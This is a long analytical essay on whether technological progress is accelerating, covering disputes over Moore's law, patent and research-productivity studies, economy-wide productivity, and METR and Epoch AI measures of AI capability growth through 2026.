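In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a trend through five points, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* recounts. He claimed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, counting only the chips with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he slowed the rate to a doubling every two years and, as Tuomi points out, quietly switched to the most complex chips on the market. In the popular version of Moore's law, the doubling takes 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving. Other writers then extended the law from components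 to processing power, then to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of computing, and each of these extensions needs its own evidence.

Tuomi checked these versions against the record. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years would have produced 52 million by then, and doubling every 18 months about 1.5 billion. But the pace between those dates was uneven. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, and only every 54 months across the early Pentium families. They jumped at the end largely because Intel had begun to put memory on the same chip. Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". That seems too harsh a verdict on the two-year version as a long-run average, but a fair one on any claim that transistor counts doubled at regular intervals.

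Tuomi's evidence on prices is more mixed than he suggests. By the early 1990s, economists had estimated that computer prices, adjusted for quality, were falling by 20–30% a year. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 32 to 45 months, but that is how long a quantity growing by 20–30% a year takes to double. Prices falling at those rates halve every 23 to 37 months, so the popular figure of 18 months was still too fast, though by less than he thought. In one series he cites, the fall in desktop computer prices accelerated from 18% a year up to 1989 to 34% a year in the next five years and 41% a year in the five after that. Another estimate in the same article, made with a different method, is that personal computer prices fell by only about 17% a year from 1995 to 2000.

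Kurzweil replied by citing two computers, a quarter-MIPS (million instructions per second) machine he used at MIT in 1967 and a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. If Tuomi was right, he wrote, these machines "never really existed". The MIT machine had cost several million dollars. If it cost $4 million, speed per dollar had risen eight-million-fold, doubling about every year and a half, which is close to Nordhaus's average since 1940. Nordhaus also found that prices fell much more when based on performance than they did in official statistics, so some of the gap between Kurzweil and Tuomi probably comes from measuring raw speed rather than pricing a computer's features.

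Comparing two machines gives only an average rate of growth. Tuomi was asking whether growth was steady, rising or falling in the years between, which the comparison can't show. Kurzweil accused him of trying to prove that progress was linear, which Tuomi had not said. Muehlhauser and Rieber think the two disagreed because Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense and Kurzweil used it very loosely.

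### Joining the S-curves

Kurzweil gave a similar answer when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he had picked points to suit his curve. He replied that no calculator from 1901 beats a computer from 2001, and that adding more machines only makes the trend clearer. He said the points form a cascade of S-curves, one per paradigm. Computers have clearly improved, but whether a chain of S-curves adds up to acceleration depends on how the curves are spaced.

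If each paradigm ends up 1,000 times better than the last and a new one takes over every 20 years, performance grows by an average of 41% a year, whatever the shape of each paradigm's curve. Growth accelerates only if paradigms come faster or bring bigger gains. If they lasted 20, 15 and then 10 years, the average rates would be 41%, 58% and 100%. Gray's three periods resemble this pattern, so they are good evidence for Kurzweil. But the integrated circuit has been the leading method for more than sixty years, far longer than relays or vacuum tubes were, and the growth rate has recently fallen without a successor replacing it.

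### Other technologies improve at their own steady rates

Computing could also be a special case. Magee and his colleagues at MIT measured about 30 technologies over several decades. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports that the technologies improved by between 3.1% and 65% a year, and that each one's rate stayed roughly constant.

If technology in general were accelerating, most of these lines should bend upwards on a logarithmic scale. Straight lines with different slopes suggest that each technology improves at its own pace, set by something that doesn't change much as the rest of the world advances. Engineers in every field have had better computers for decades, but technologies in the slow fields still haven't improved nearly as fast as chips.

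Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, propose an explanation for why some technologies improve faster than others. In their model, inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, so the stock of usable ideas grows exponentially, and every technology can draw on it. How much a technology gains depends partly on how strongly its parts affect each other. A chip designer can often change one part without upsetting the others. In a machine that carries power, changing one component tends to affect those around it, and engineers spend much of their effort on side effects such as waste heat and corrosion. The gain also depends on how design performance changes with size, since some designs get much better when engineers make them smaller or larger, and others hardly improve. If this is right, computing has improved quickly because of features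 that engines and batteries lack.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) notes that the measured technologies account for less than 15% of US patents. To cover the rest, it estimates improvement rates from how central each field's patents are in the network of patent citations. Across 1,757 fields, the estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a branch of network software. The fastest-improving fields are mostly software. Because the method assigns each field a single rate, it shows how widely the rates differ but not whether any rate is rising.

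Technology as a whole could still accelerate despite these findings, because a total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Suppose two technologies contribute equally to a total, and one improves by 3% a year and the other by 65%. The total grows by 34% in the first year and by about 64% a year after ten years, although each technology improves at a constant rate. Acceleration also occurs when people switch from a slowly improving technology to one that improves faster. Benson and Magee studied how music on the internet replaced compact discs sent by post. Album delivery began to improve much faster once it depended on network speeds rather than postage rates. This kind of acceleration ends when the switch is complete, unless an even faster-improving technology appears. It also requires the faster-improving technology to keep its weight in the total, and Nordhaus's figures on consumer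 spending suggest that products with falling prices tend to become a smaller share of the total.

The MIT findings contradict those of Nagy and colleagues less than they seem to. A rate can be constant for several decades and still be higher than it was a century earlier. Both would be true if technologies mostly improve at a steady pace and occasionally shift to a faster one.

### Eight centuries of small arms

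One much longer record seems to show accelerating progress in a technology outside computing, infantry weapons. For *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), Kott, Perconti and Leslie gathered data on more than 120 weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. No single feature improved regularly. An English longbow of 1180 could shoot five arrows a minute to 75 metres, while an early firearm of 1455 could fire only one shot a minute to 50 metres, but its projectile was five times as fast.

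The three researchers, who work for the US Army, therefore combined four features into an index:

index = constant × V^2 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

where V is the projectile's speed, D the effective range, M the projectile's mass and R the rate of fire. Since 1200 the growth rate of this index has risen in a straight line. By their formula, it was about 0.8% a year in 1400 and 3.1% in 2000, so the doubling time fell from about 90 years to 23.

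That is acceleration in the strict sense, and it lasted for 800 years. But they chose the powers in the index to make the trend as regular as possible, which partly explains its smoothness. A plain exponential, fitted with its own set of powers, accounts for 94.2% of the variation, compared with 95.5% for the accelerating curve. They rejected the exponential mainly because it gave rate of fire almost no weight, which they found implausible for guns. A curve with a single break in 1832 fitted slightly better than either, though it has more adjustable parameters. Even if the accelerating curve is right, after 800 years small arms were improving only as fast as the slowest technology that Magee's group measured.

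### Moore's law, Wright's law and the error of forecasts

Engineers often use "Moore's law" for any technology that improves by a constant percentage each year. Its main rival is Wright's law, after a 1936 study by the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. On this view, progress comes from production, and cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

cost = a·X^(−b)

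where X is total production to date, a is a constant and b measures how fast the makers learn. If b is 0.32, every doubling of X cuts the cost by 20%.

When X grows exponentially at a rate g, cost also falls exponentially, at the rate b·g, and the two laws fit the data equally well. But their predictions differ if people change course. Under Wright's law, a government could speed up a technology by buying more of it or slow it down by buying less, whereas under Moore's law cost depends only on the date. Moore's law is therefore much more compatible with the idea that technology follows its own path.

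Wartime production helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, because governments suddenly order far more of some goods than earlier trends would have predicted. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military production in the Second World War, in which François Lafond and others found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Singh and colleagues also report that Magee's group found steady improvement even in fields where the number of patents was not growing exponentially, and took this as a sign that progress doesn't depend on effort. But patents are a crude measure of effort, and the chip industry has needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

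In 2016 Lafond and Doyne Farmer, one of Nagy's co-authors, studied how far real technologies stray from such trends. By Singh and colleagues' account, they found that performance follows a random walk around an exponential. Each year's improvement is the usual percentage plus some luck, and the luck is permanent: after a bad year, the technology carries on from its new, lower position and does not catch up. If the luck in one year is independent of the next, the typical error of a forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

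σ·√(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's luck, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is how many years of data went into it. The first term is luck still to come. The second arises because luck in the past has distorted the estimate of the trend. With 20 years of data and σ of 10%, the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.3 after five years, 1.9 after twenty and nearly 4 after fifty.

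A 1.9-fold error amounts to about 21 years of progress in a field improving at 3% a year, but only about 15 months in one improving at 65%. Someone who predicts when computers will reach a certain speed can therefore misjudge their performance badly and still get the date nearly right, provided that the underlying rate doesn't change. Acceleration is also harder to detect if departures from the trend are permanent, rather than fading with time as Nagy and colleagues assumed. A run of good decades could then bend a record upwards even though the underlying rate had stayed the same.

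## Studies of research effort, invention and productivity

Performance curves track existing technologies. They don't measure the invention of new kinds of technology or how many people work to keep each curve rising. Researchers who have tried to measure these things have produced the strongest evidence against a general acceleration, though some of it has turned out to be weaker than it first looked.

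### Inventions per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who developed navigation systems for the US Navy, estimated the rate of invention per person. He took 7,198 events from a published history of science and technology, starting in the fifteenth century, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. He reasoned that if technology had no limit in sight, each generation would have more to build on, so the rate would rise exponentially. If there were a limit, the rate would rise, peak and fall in a bell curve.

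The data looked more like the bell curve. They peaked around 1845, and Huebner's fitted curve peaks in 1873. Adler (2005) reports in the New Scientist article *Entering a dark age of innovation* that by the early 2000s the world was producing seven important developments a year per billion people, the same rate as in 1600. Huebner also looked at US patents per person, partly because most people in poor countries have little chance to add to world technology. That rate peaked in 1916.

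He estimated that the world had reached 85% of technology's economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. Those percentages depend heavily on the choice of curve. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one to a count of inventions will always produce a limit.

Inventions per head is also an odd way to measure the pace of technology. The total number of events on Huebner's fitted curve rose from about 21 a year in 1873 to about 40 in the 1970s, then slipped to about 36 in 2000. If each event improved technology by the same percentage, technology would have accelerated for a century and then stopped accelerating. In Kremer's model of population and invention, growth speeds up even though each person's chance of inventing something stays the same.

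John Smart accepted Huebner's findings but thought the counts missed where innovation now happens. He told Adler that it has moved "under the hood", into the computing behind a product's design, manufacture and supply. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) gives Smart's example of the car, which a historian lists as one invention although a Model T and a Toyota Prius share little technology. Huebner answered that an innovation that chroniclers of technology don't notice is probably minor, whether a human or a machine produced it.

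*A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), a post on the forum MetaFilter, relays a second explanation from Smart's review of the paper, that people may lose interest in developing technology further as they grow richer and it meets more of their needs. Bailey reported that patents per head halved between the peak and 1985, then recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Smart found that they had since reached 95%. This recovery is hard to reconcile with a bell curve, which keeps falling after its peak.

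Historians' lists surely miss many small improvements, but an incomplete count doesn't show that the uncounted improvements are accelerating, and Smart conceded that "we're not measuring that very well". He also believed that humans were losing control of innovation. A car designed with a lot of computation is poor evidence for this, since engineers still decide what to design.

Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, but his own charts of shrinking gaps between milestones also depend on lists. The decline doesn't come from one book's choice of inventions. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a 2012 comparison by Woodley in which Huebner's index correlated at 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, which were gathered for a different purpose. Both could still undercount recent inventions whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

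### Disruptive papers and breakthrough patents

Citations provide a far larger sample and don't require a historian to pick the important events. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk published an analysis in Nature of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, arguing that both had become less disruptive. They used a score called the CD index:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The counts cover five years of citations. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors stop citing that work and the score approaches 1. If it strengthens earlier work, they cite both and the score moves towards −1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA gets 0.62.

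The average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010. For patents on drugs and medicine, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Even on these figures, the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed about the same, while the number of other papers and patents grew enormously.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped papers with that score from the original charts, but they were still in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have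 references. As record-keeping improved over the decades, these false perfect scores became rarer and the average fell.

Only about 4% of papers in the main database had the perfect score, but the decline almost disappears without them. For patents, the decline shrinks a good deal but remains. Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references, and found nearly the same decline in the shuffled data.

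Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a statistically significant decline remains after the suspect records are removed. They had also found that titles use a shrinking variety of words, a measure that doesn't depend on references, but the share of distinct words tends to fall in any growing body of text. The decline may well be real, but it is much smaller than the one that made the study famous. For patents, even the direction of the trend is in dispute. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

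*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), by Bryan Kelly and colleagues, uses the text of US patents since 1840, rather than citations, to identify breakthroughs. As Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains, a patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The top 5% include the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food. The breakthroughs came in waves: electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications from the 1980s.

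These waves fit neither Huebner's long decline nor a smooth acceleration. They are roughly half a century apart, and the second gap is no shorter than the first, whereas Kurzweil's milestones should come closer together over time. Three waves are too few to establish a pattern, and the method can't identify a recent breakthrough until similar patents have followed it.

### The rising cost of steady progress

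Instead of counting inventions, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They define research productivity through the equation

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate can be for any measure of progress, such as chip density or crop yield. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes spending on equipment as well as people. Research productivity would be constant if a fixed research effort improved a technology by the same percentage every year.

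Moore's law is their best-known case. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is growth of 35% a year compounded continuously, or 41% from one year to the next. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. Since density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about once a decade. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

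The pattern is similar elsewhere. Asterisk reports their finding that yields of major US crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

If research productivity in chips had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, or more than 600% a year. That would have been spectacular acceleration. Instead, all the extra effort went into keeping the doubling time at two years. This can't continue indefinitely with human researchers, because a workforce that grows by 7% a year must eventually outgrow the population it comes from. If their number levels off while research productivity keeps falling, progress continues at a falling percentage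 rate. (Whether machines could supply the missing effort is a question for models of automated research.)

The economist Martin Weitzman offered a reason why invention might accelerate early in history and settle down later. As in Basnet and Magee's model, inventors combine old ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows very rapidly. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman argued that people at first have enough resources to investigate every idea, and each new one speeds up progress. Eventually there are far more ideas than anyone can investigate, and the amount of research effort determines the pace of progress.

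Some economists object to the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, points out that after 25 doublings chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The comment argues that it would hardly be surprising if the step from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling (the multiple in that version). On this view, "harder to find" is a strange description, because each researcher now adds vastly more components to a chip than one did in 1971.

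The complaint about the title is reasonable, but it doesn't affect what the study implies for acceleration. Chip density grew at a constant percentage rate even as research effort rose 18-fold.

### More ideas, less growth

A more serious weakness of the equation is that it measures the supply of ideas by the growth that follows. Asterisk gives the example of researchers who develop better seeds that farmers don't buy. Crop yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though the researchers had succeeded.

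*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on patenting by US firms to examine separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to productivity growth. Average patents per unit of research input rose. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but average growth after accounting for patents fell.

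Asterisk, discussing an earlier version of the paper, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, though the ratio varies so much that it may not have risen at all. Firms could also be patenting more trivial inventions. But when Fort and colleagues counted only breakthroughs, as identified by Kelly's text measure, they found that firms were producing three times as many per research dollar as in 1977. Meanwhile, the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. Asterisk's explanation is that productive firms no longer take customers from unproductive ones as readily as they once did, so good ideas spread more slowly through the economy.

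*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, also finds that research has become more effective, in this case in manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. It suggests that the gains don't last because new ideas make rivals' technologies obsolete faster.

These findings count against the view that researchers are running out of ideas, but patents are an unreliable measure of invention. Lawmakers have changed patent rules several times, and a firm may file more patents to fend off competitors without inventing more. The findings also do not amount to acceleration. A 50% rise over 45 years adds only about 0.9 percentage points a year to the growth of patents, on top of the growth in research spending.

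The dispute matters for forecasts about AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of artificial researchers should raise growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the constraint on growth may lie elsewhere if Fort and colleagues are right. Laboratories could then produce many more inventions without the economy growing much faster.

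### Productivity in the whole economy

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University is the best-known economist to argue that technology has lost some of its power to raise living standards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finding 'the next big thing'* gives his figures for total factor productivity in the United States, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. It grew by around 2% a year from 1920 to 1970 and has grown by 0.7% a year since. Gordon argues that growth slowed because inventions such as electric light, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed life in ways that can happen only once.

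Productivity growth slowed in other countries too. The World Economic Forum's *Is innovation exploding or expiring?* (2014) cites a Chicago Fed study of 21 advanced economies, in which all but one had lower productivity growth from 2000 to 2010 than in the decade before. In the United States, growth in output per hour recovered between 1996 and 2004, then fell again.

In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, found that total factor productivity in the United States and other advanced economies fits a straight line better than an exponential curve, growing by a roughly constant amount each year. Percentage growth can therefore fall even when the yearly gains do not shrink. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points every year, its growth rate is 2% at first, 1% after fifty years and 0.67% after a hundred. In the faster-than-exponential equation,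 constant yearly gains correspond to an e of −1, while acceleration requires an e above zero.

Constant yearly gains would account for most, but not all, of the fall in productivity growth from 2% to 0.7% in Gordon's figures. At 2% a year, productivity rises from 100 to 269 in fifty years, an average gain of 3.4 points a year. If it kept gaining 3.4 points a year for the next 45 years, its growth rate would average about 1%.

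Philippon's line occasionally gets steeper. In the United States, the yearly increase became larger around 1930 and has stayed about that size since. Technology may therefore speed up now and then without accelerating continuously, as the waves of breakthrough patents also suggest.

US productivity growth has picked up since the 2010s, and output per hour has recently risen by about 2% a year. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gordon's 0.7%, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. It is close to the average since the Second World War. The recent pickup could be the start of an acceleration or a temporary rise like that of 1996–2004, but growth has not yet exceeded past rates.

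### Late or uncounted benefits

Naked Capitalism's *The Prospects for Technology-Driven Growth* (2016) describes slowing growth and flourishing science as two "competing truths" about advanced economies. Optimists reconcile them by arguing that output responds to new technology only after a delay, or that official statistics miss much of the benefit.

The history of computers partly supports the first argument. Intel's first microprocessor came out in 1971, but US productivity growth didn't recover until 1996. The economist John Fernald, quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, thinks it is hard to tell how revolutionary an innovation will be "until after the fact". A similar delay could easily explain why AI, which few companies used for skilled work before the mid-2020s, has had little visible effect on productivity so far.

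The delay between new technology and its effect on output is much less useful as a defence of long-run acceleration, because a fixed delay moves a curve to the right without flattening it. If technology had been accelerating since 1950 and output followed 25 years behind, output growth should have started to speed up in about 1975 and kept speeding up. Instead, growth in the United States revived two decades after that, and the revival lasted eight years. Delays could hide a continuing acceleration only if they kept getting longer.

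The second argument starts from a real defect in national accounts, which predate the digital economy and don't fully capture innovation, as *Measuring and Accounting for Innovation in the Twenty-First Century* notes. When a free phone map replaces a paper one that people used to buy, measured output can fall even though people are better off.

But statisticians also missed many of the benefits of earlier inventions, such as antibiotics and domestic refrigerators. If they miss half a percentage point of growth in every period, the slowdown in productivity growth stays the same size. For there to have been no slowdown, they would have to be missing 1.3 points a year more now than before 1970. Even if the earlier statistics had been perfect, true output after fifty years would be 1.9 times the official figure. That would only bring growth back to a steady 2%. For productivity to have accelerated,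 the unmeasured benefits would have to be larger still and grow faster every decade.

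## Benchmark records of AI systems over time

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI systems, show an improvement as soon as somebody runs them, while productivity statistics reflect a new technology years late. But as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon get nearly everything on a test right, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old.

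METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Epoch AI have each built a measure that outlasts any single test. On both measures, publicly available models have improved faster since 2024 than before. People disagree about whether that speed-up will last and whether there has been another since.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can grade. In the first study, according to a review of it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned bonuses for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after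 eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task.

Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

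METR published its first results in March 2025. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. That is ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, although METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024.

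METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The horizon still doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, with a margin of error from 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year, respectively.

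The choice of tasks accounts for some of this. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
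| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the others come from METR's January estimates. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The ranges widen because METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR estimated about sixteen hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not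 reliably measure anything longer.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human testers were few and unrepresentative. That matters more for the length of the horizons than for their growth. If every human time were too long by the same factor, correcting them would lower every point on METR's logarithmic chart by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend and found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if the errors grow with task length, for instance because better programmers attempted the harder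 tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

### What a sixteen-hour horizon means

A sixteen-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

They also fail half the time at that length, and trying again often doesn't help. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

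Models reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. With those two figures in the formula above, b is about 0.53, and the curve reaches 90% success only for tasks of about 13 minutes. The 13-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR says that it would need many more short tasks to measure very high reliability. But the estimate supports Marcus's argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these systems.

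METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The instructions are complete and nobody has to be consulted. The testers started without background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new hire, not for someone who knows the project. METR scored its tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. The longer ones averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

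Some evidence now comes from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents could complete, unaided, 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. Both figures had at least doubled since March. But a model with a sixteen-hour horizon would by definition succeed more than half the time on METR tasks that short, so either OpenAI's agents had much shorter horizons or its research is harder than METR's tasks of the same length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* favours the second explanation and bases a wider sceptical case on it.

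### How Epoch AI puts many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a score built from nearly 40 benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It rests on the idea that a model's results depend on how able the model is and how hard the test is, and that both can be worked out together from a large table of results. In the version that Epoch AI uses for individual mathematics questions, the chance that a model answers correctly is

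p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI simply sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than GPT-5, and the index has no percentage growth rate. What a steady rise means can be seen by rearranging the formula:

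p / (1 − p) = e^(a(θ − d))

The left side is the odds of a correct answer. If θ rises by the same amount every year, the odds are multiplied by the same number every year. A straight line on this kind of index therefore means that the odds are growing exponentially, and a line that gets steeper means that their growth rate is rising.

### Epoch AI's test for a change of slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

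They tried this on four measures. On three of them, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The line for reasoning models began higher and rose two to three times as steeply as the other. Several curves that bend upwards continuously also predicted well on at least one measure, so the test shows that progress sped up but not which kind of curve it followed. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of data on information technology.

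The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained their models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so acceleration would have been hard to detect.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The highest score was 162.5 (margin of error 159.3 to 165.8), which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June. No model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line stood at 164.5. That gap is too short to count as a slowdown, since three and a half months passed between records in early 2025.

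### Start dates, models and scales

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, used scores back to December 2021 and found that the rate of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to 15. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The later analysis probably found a lower starting rate because its series begins with GPT-4, which leaves out the leap to that model and opens with a nearly flat year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the record was only 126.5.

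The choice of starting model can affect whether progress appears to accelerate. The first reasoning model on Epoch AI's line, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024. From then until GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 14.8 points a year, and from GPT-5 to Fable 5 it rose by 14.9 points a year, which is no acceleration. But o1 scored 142.7 three months after o1-mini. If the line starts at o1, the record rose by 11.5 points a year up to GPT-5, and the later rate of 14.9 looks like a 30% speed-up.

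How large an advance Mythos was depends on which models it is compared with. Todd notes that on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, it made about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's own index, but these were converted from Anthropic's scores. So Mythos was a leap for Anthropic, which had been behind, but much less of one for the industry. On METR's time horizons, a model's position relative to the trend also depends on the required success rate. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it at 80%.

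*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a chart can show acceleration only if equal steps on its scale represent equal amounts of what it measures. Temperatures in Celsius meet this requirement, but there is no good reason to think that AI scores do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models moved through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent surge in 2024 may come from the scale.

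The choice of scale can change how fast progress appears to be. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. At a rate of 10% an hour, its 50% horizon is about 0.69/0.1, or 7 hours. Now suppose engineers lower the rate by one percentage point every quarter. The horizon is 14 hours once the rate reaches 5%, 69 hours at 1%, and infinite a quarter later, when the rate reaches zero. The same improvement would appear as a straight line on a chart of mistake rates and as faster-than-exponential growth on a chart of horizons.

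### Was the speed-up temporary?

Several writers think that the faster pace since 2024 came from a one-time shift of computing power to reinforcement learning, which used to take up a tiny share of the total spent on training. A company that starts at 1% can multiply that share by ten twice before it reaches 100%, and after that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. On these grounds, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that horizons would go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. It also considers whether models were improving because they used more computing power to answer each question, which cost would limit.

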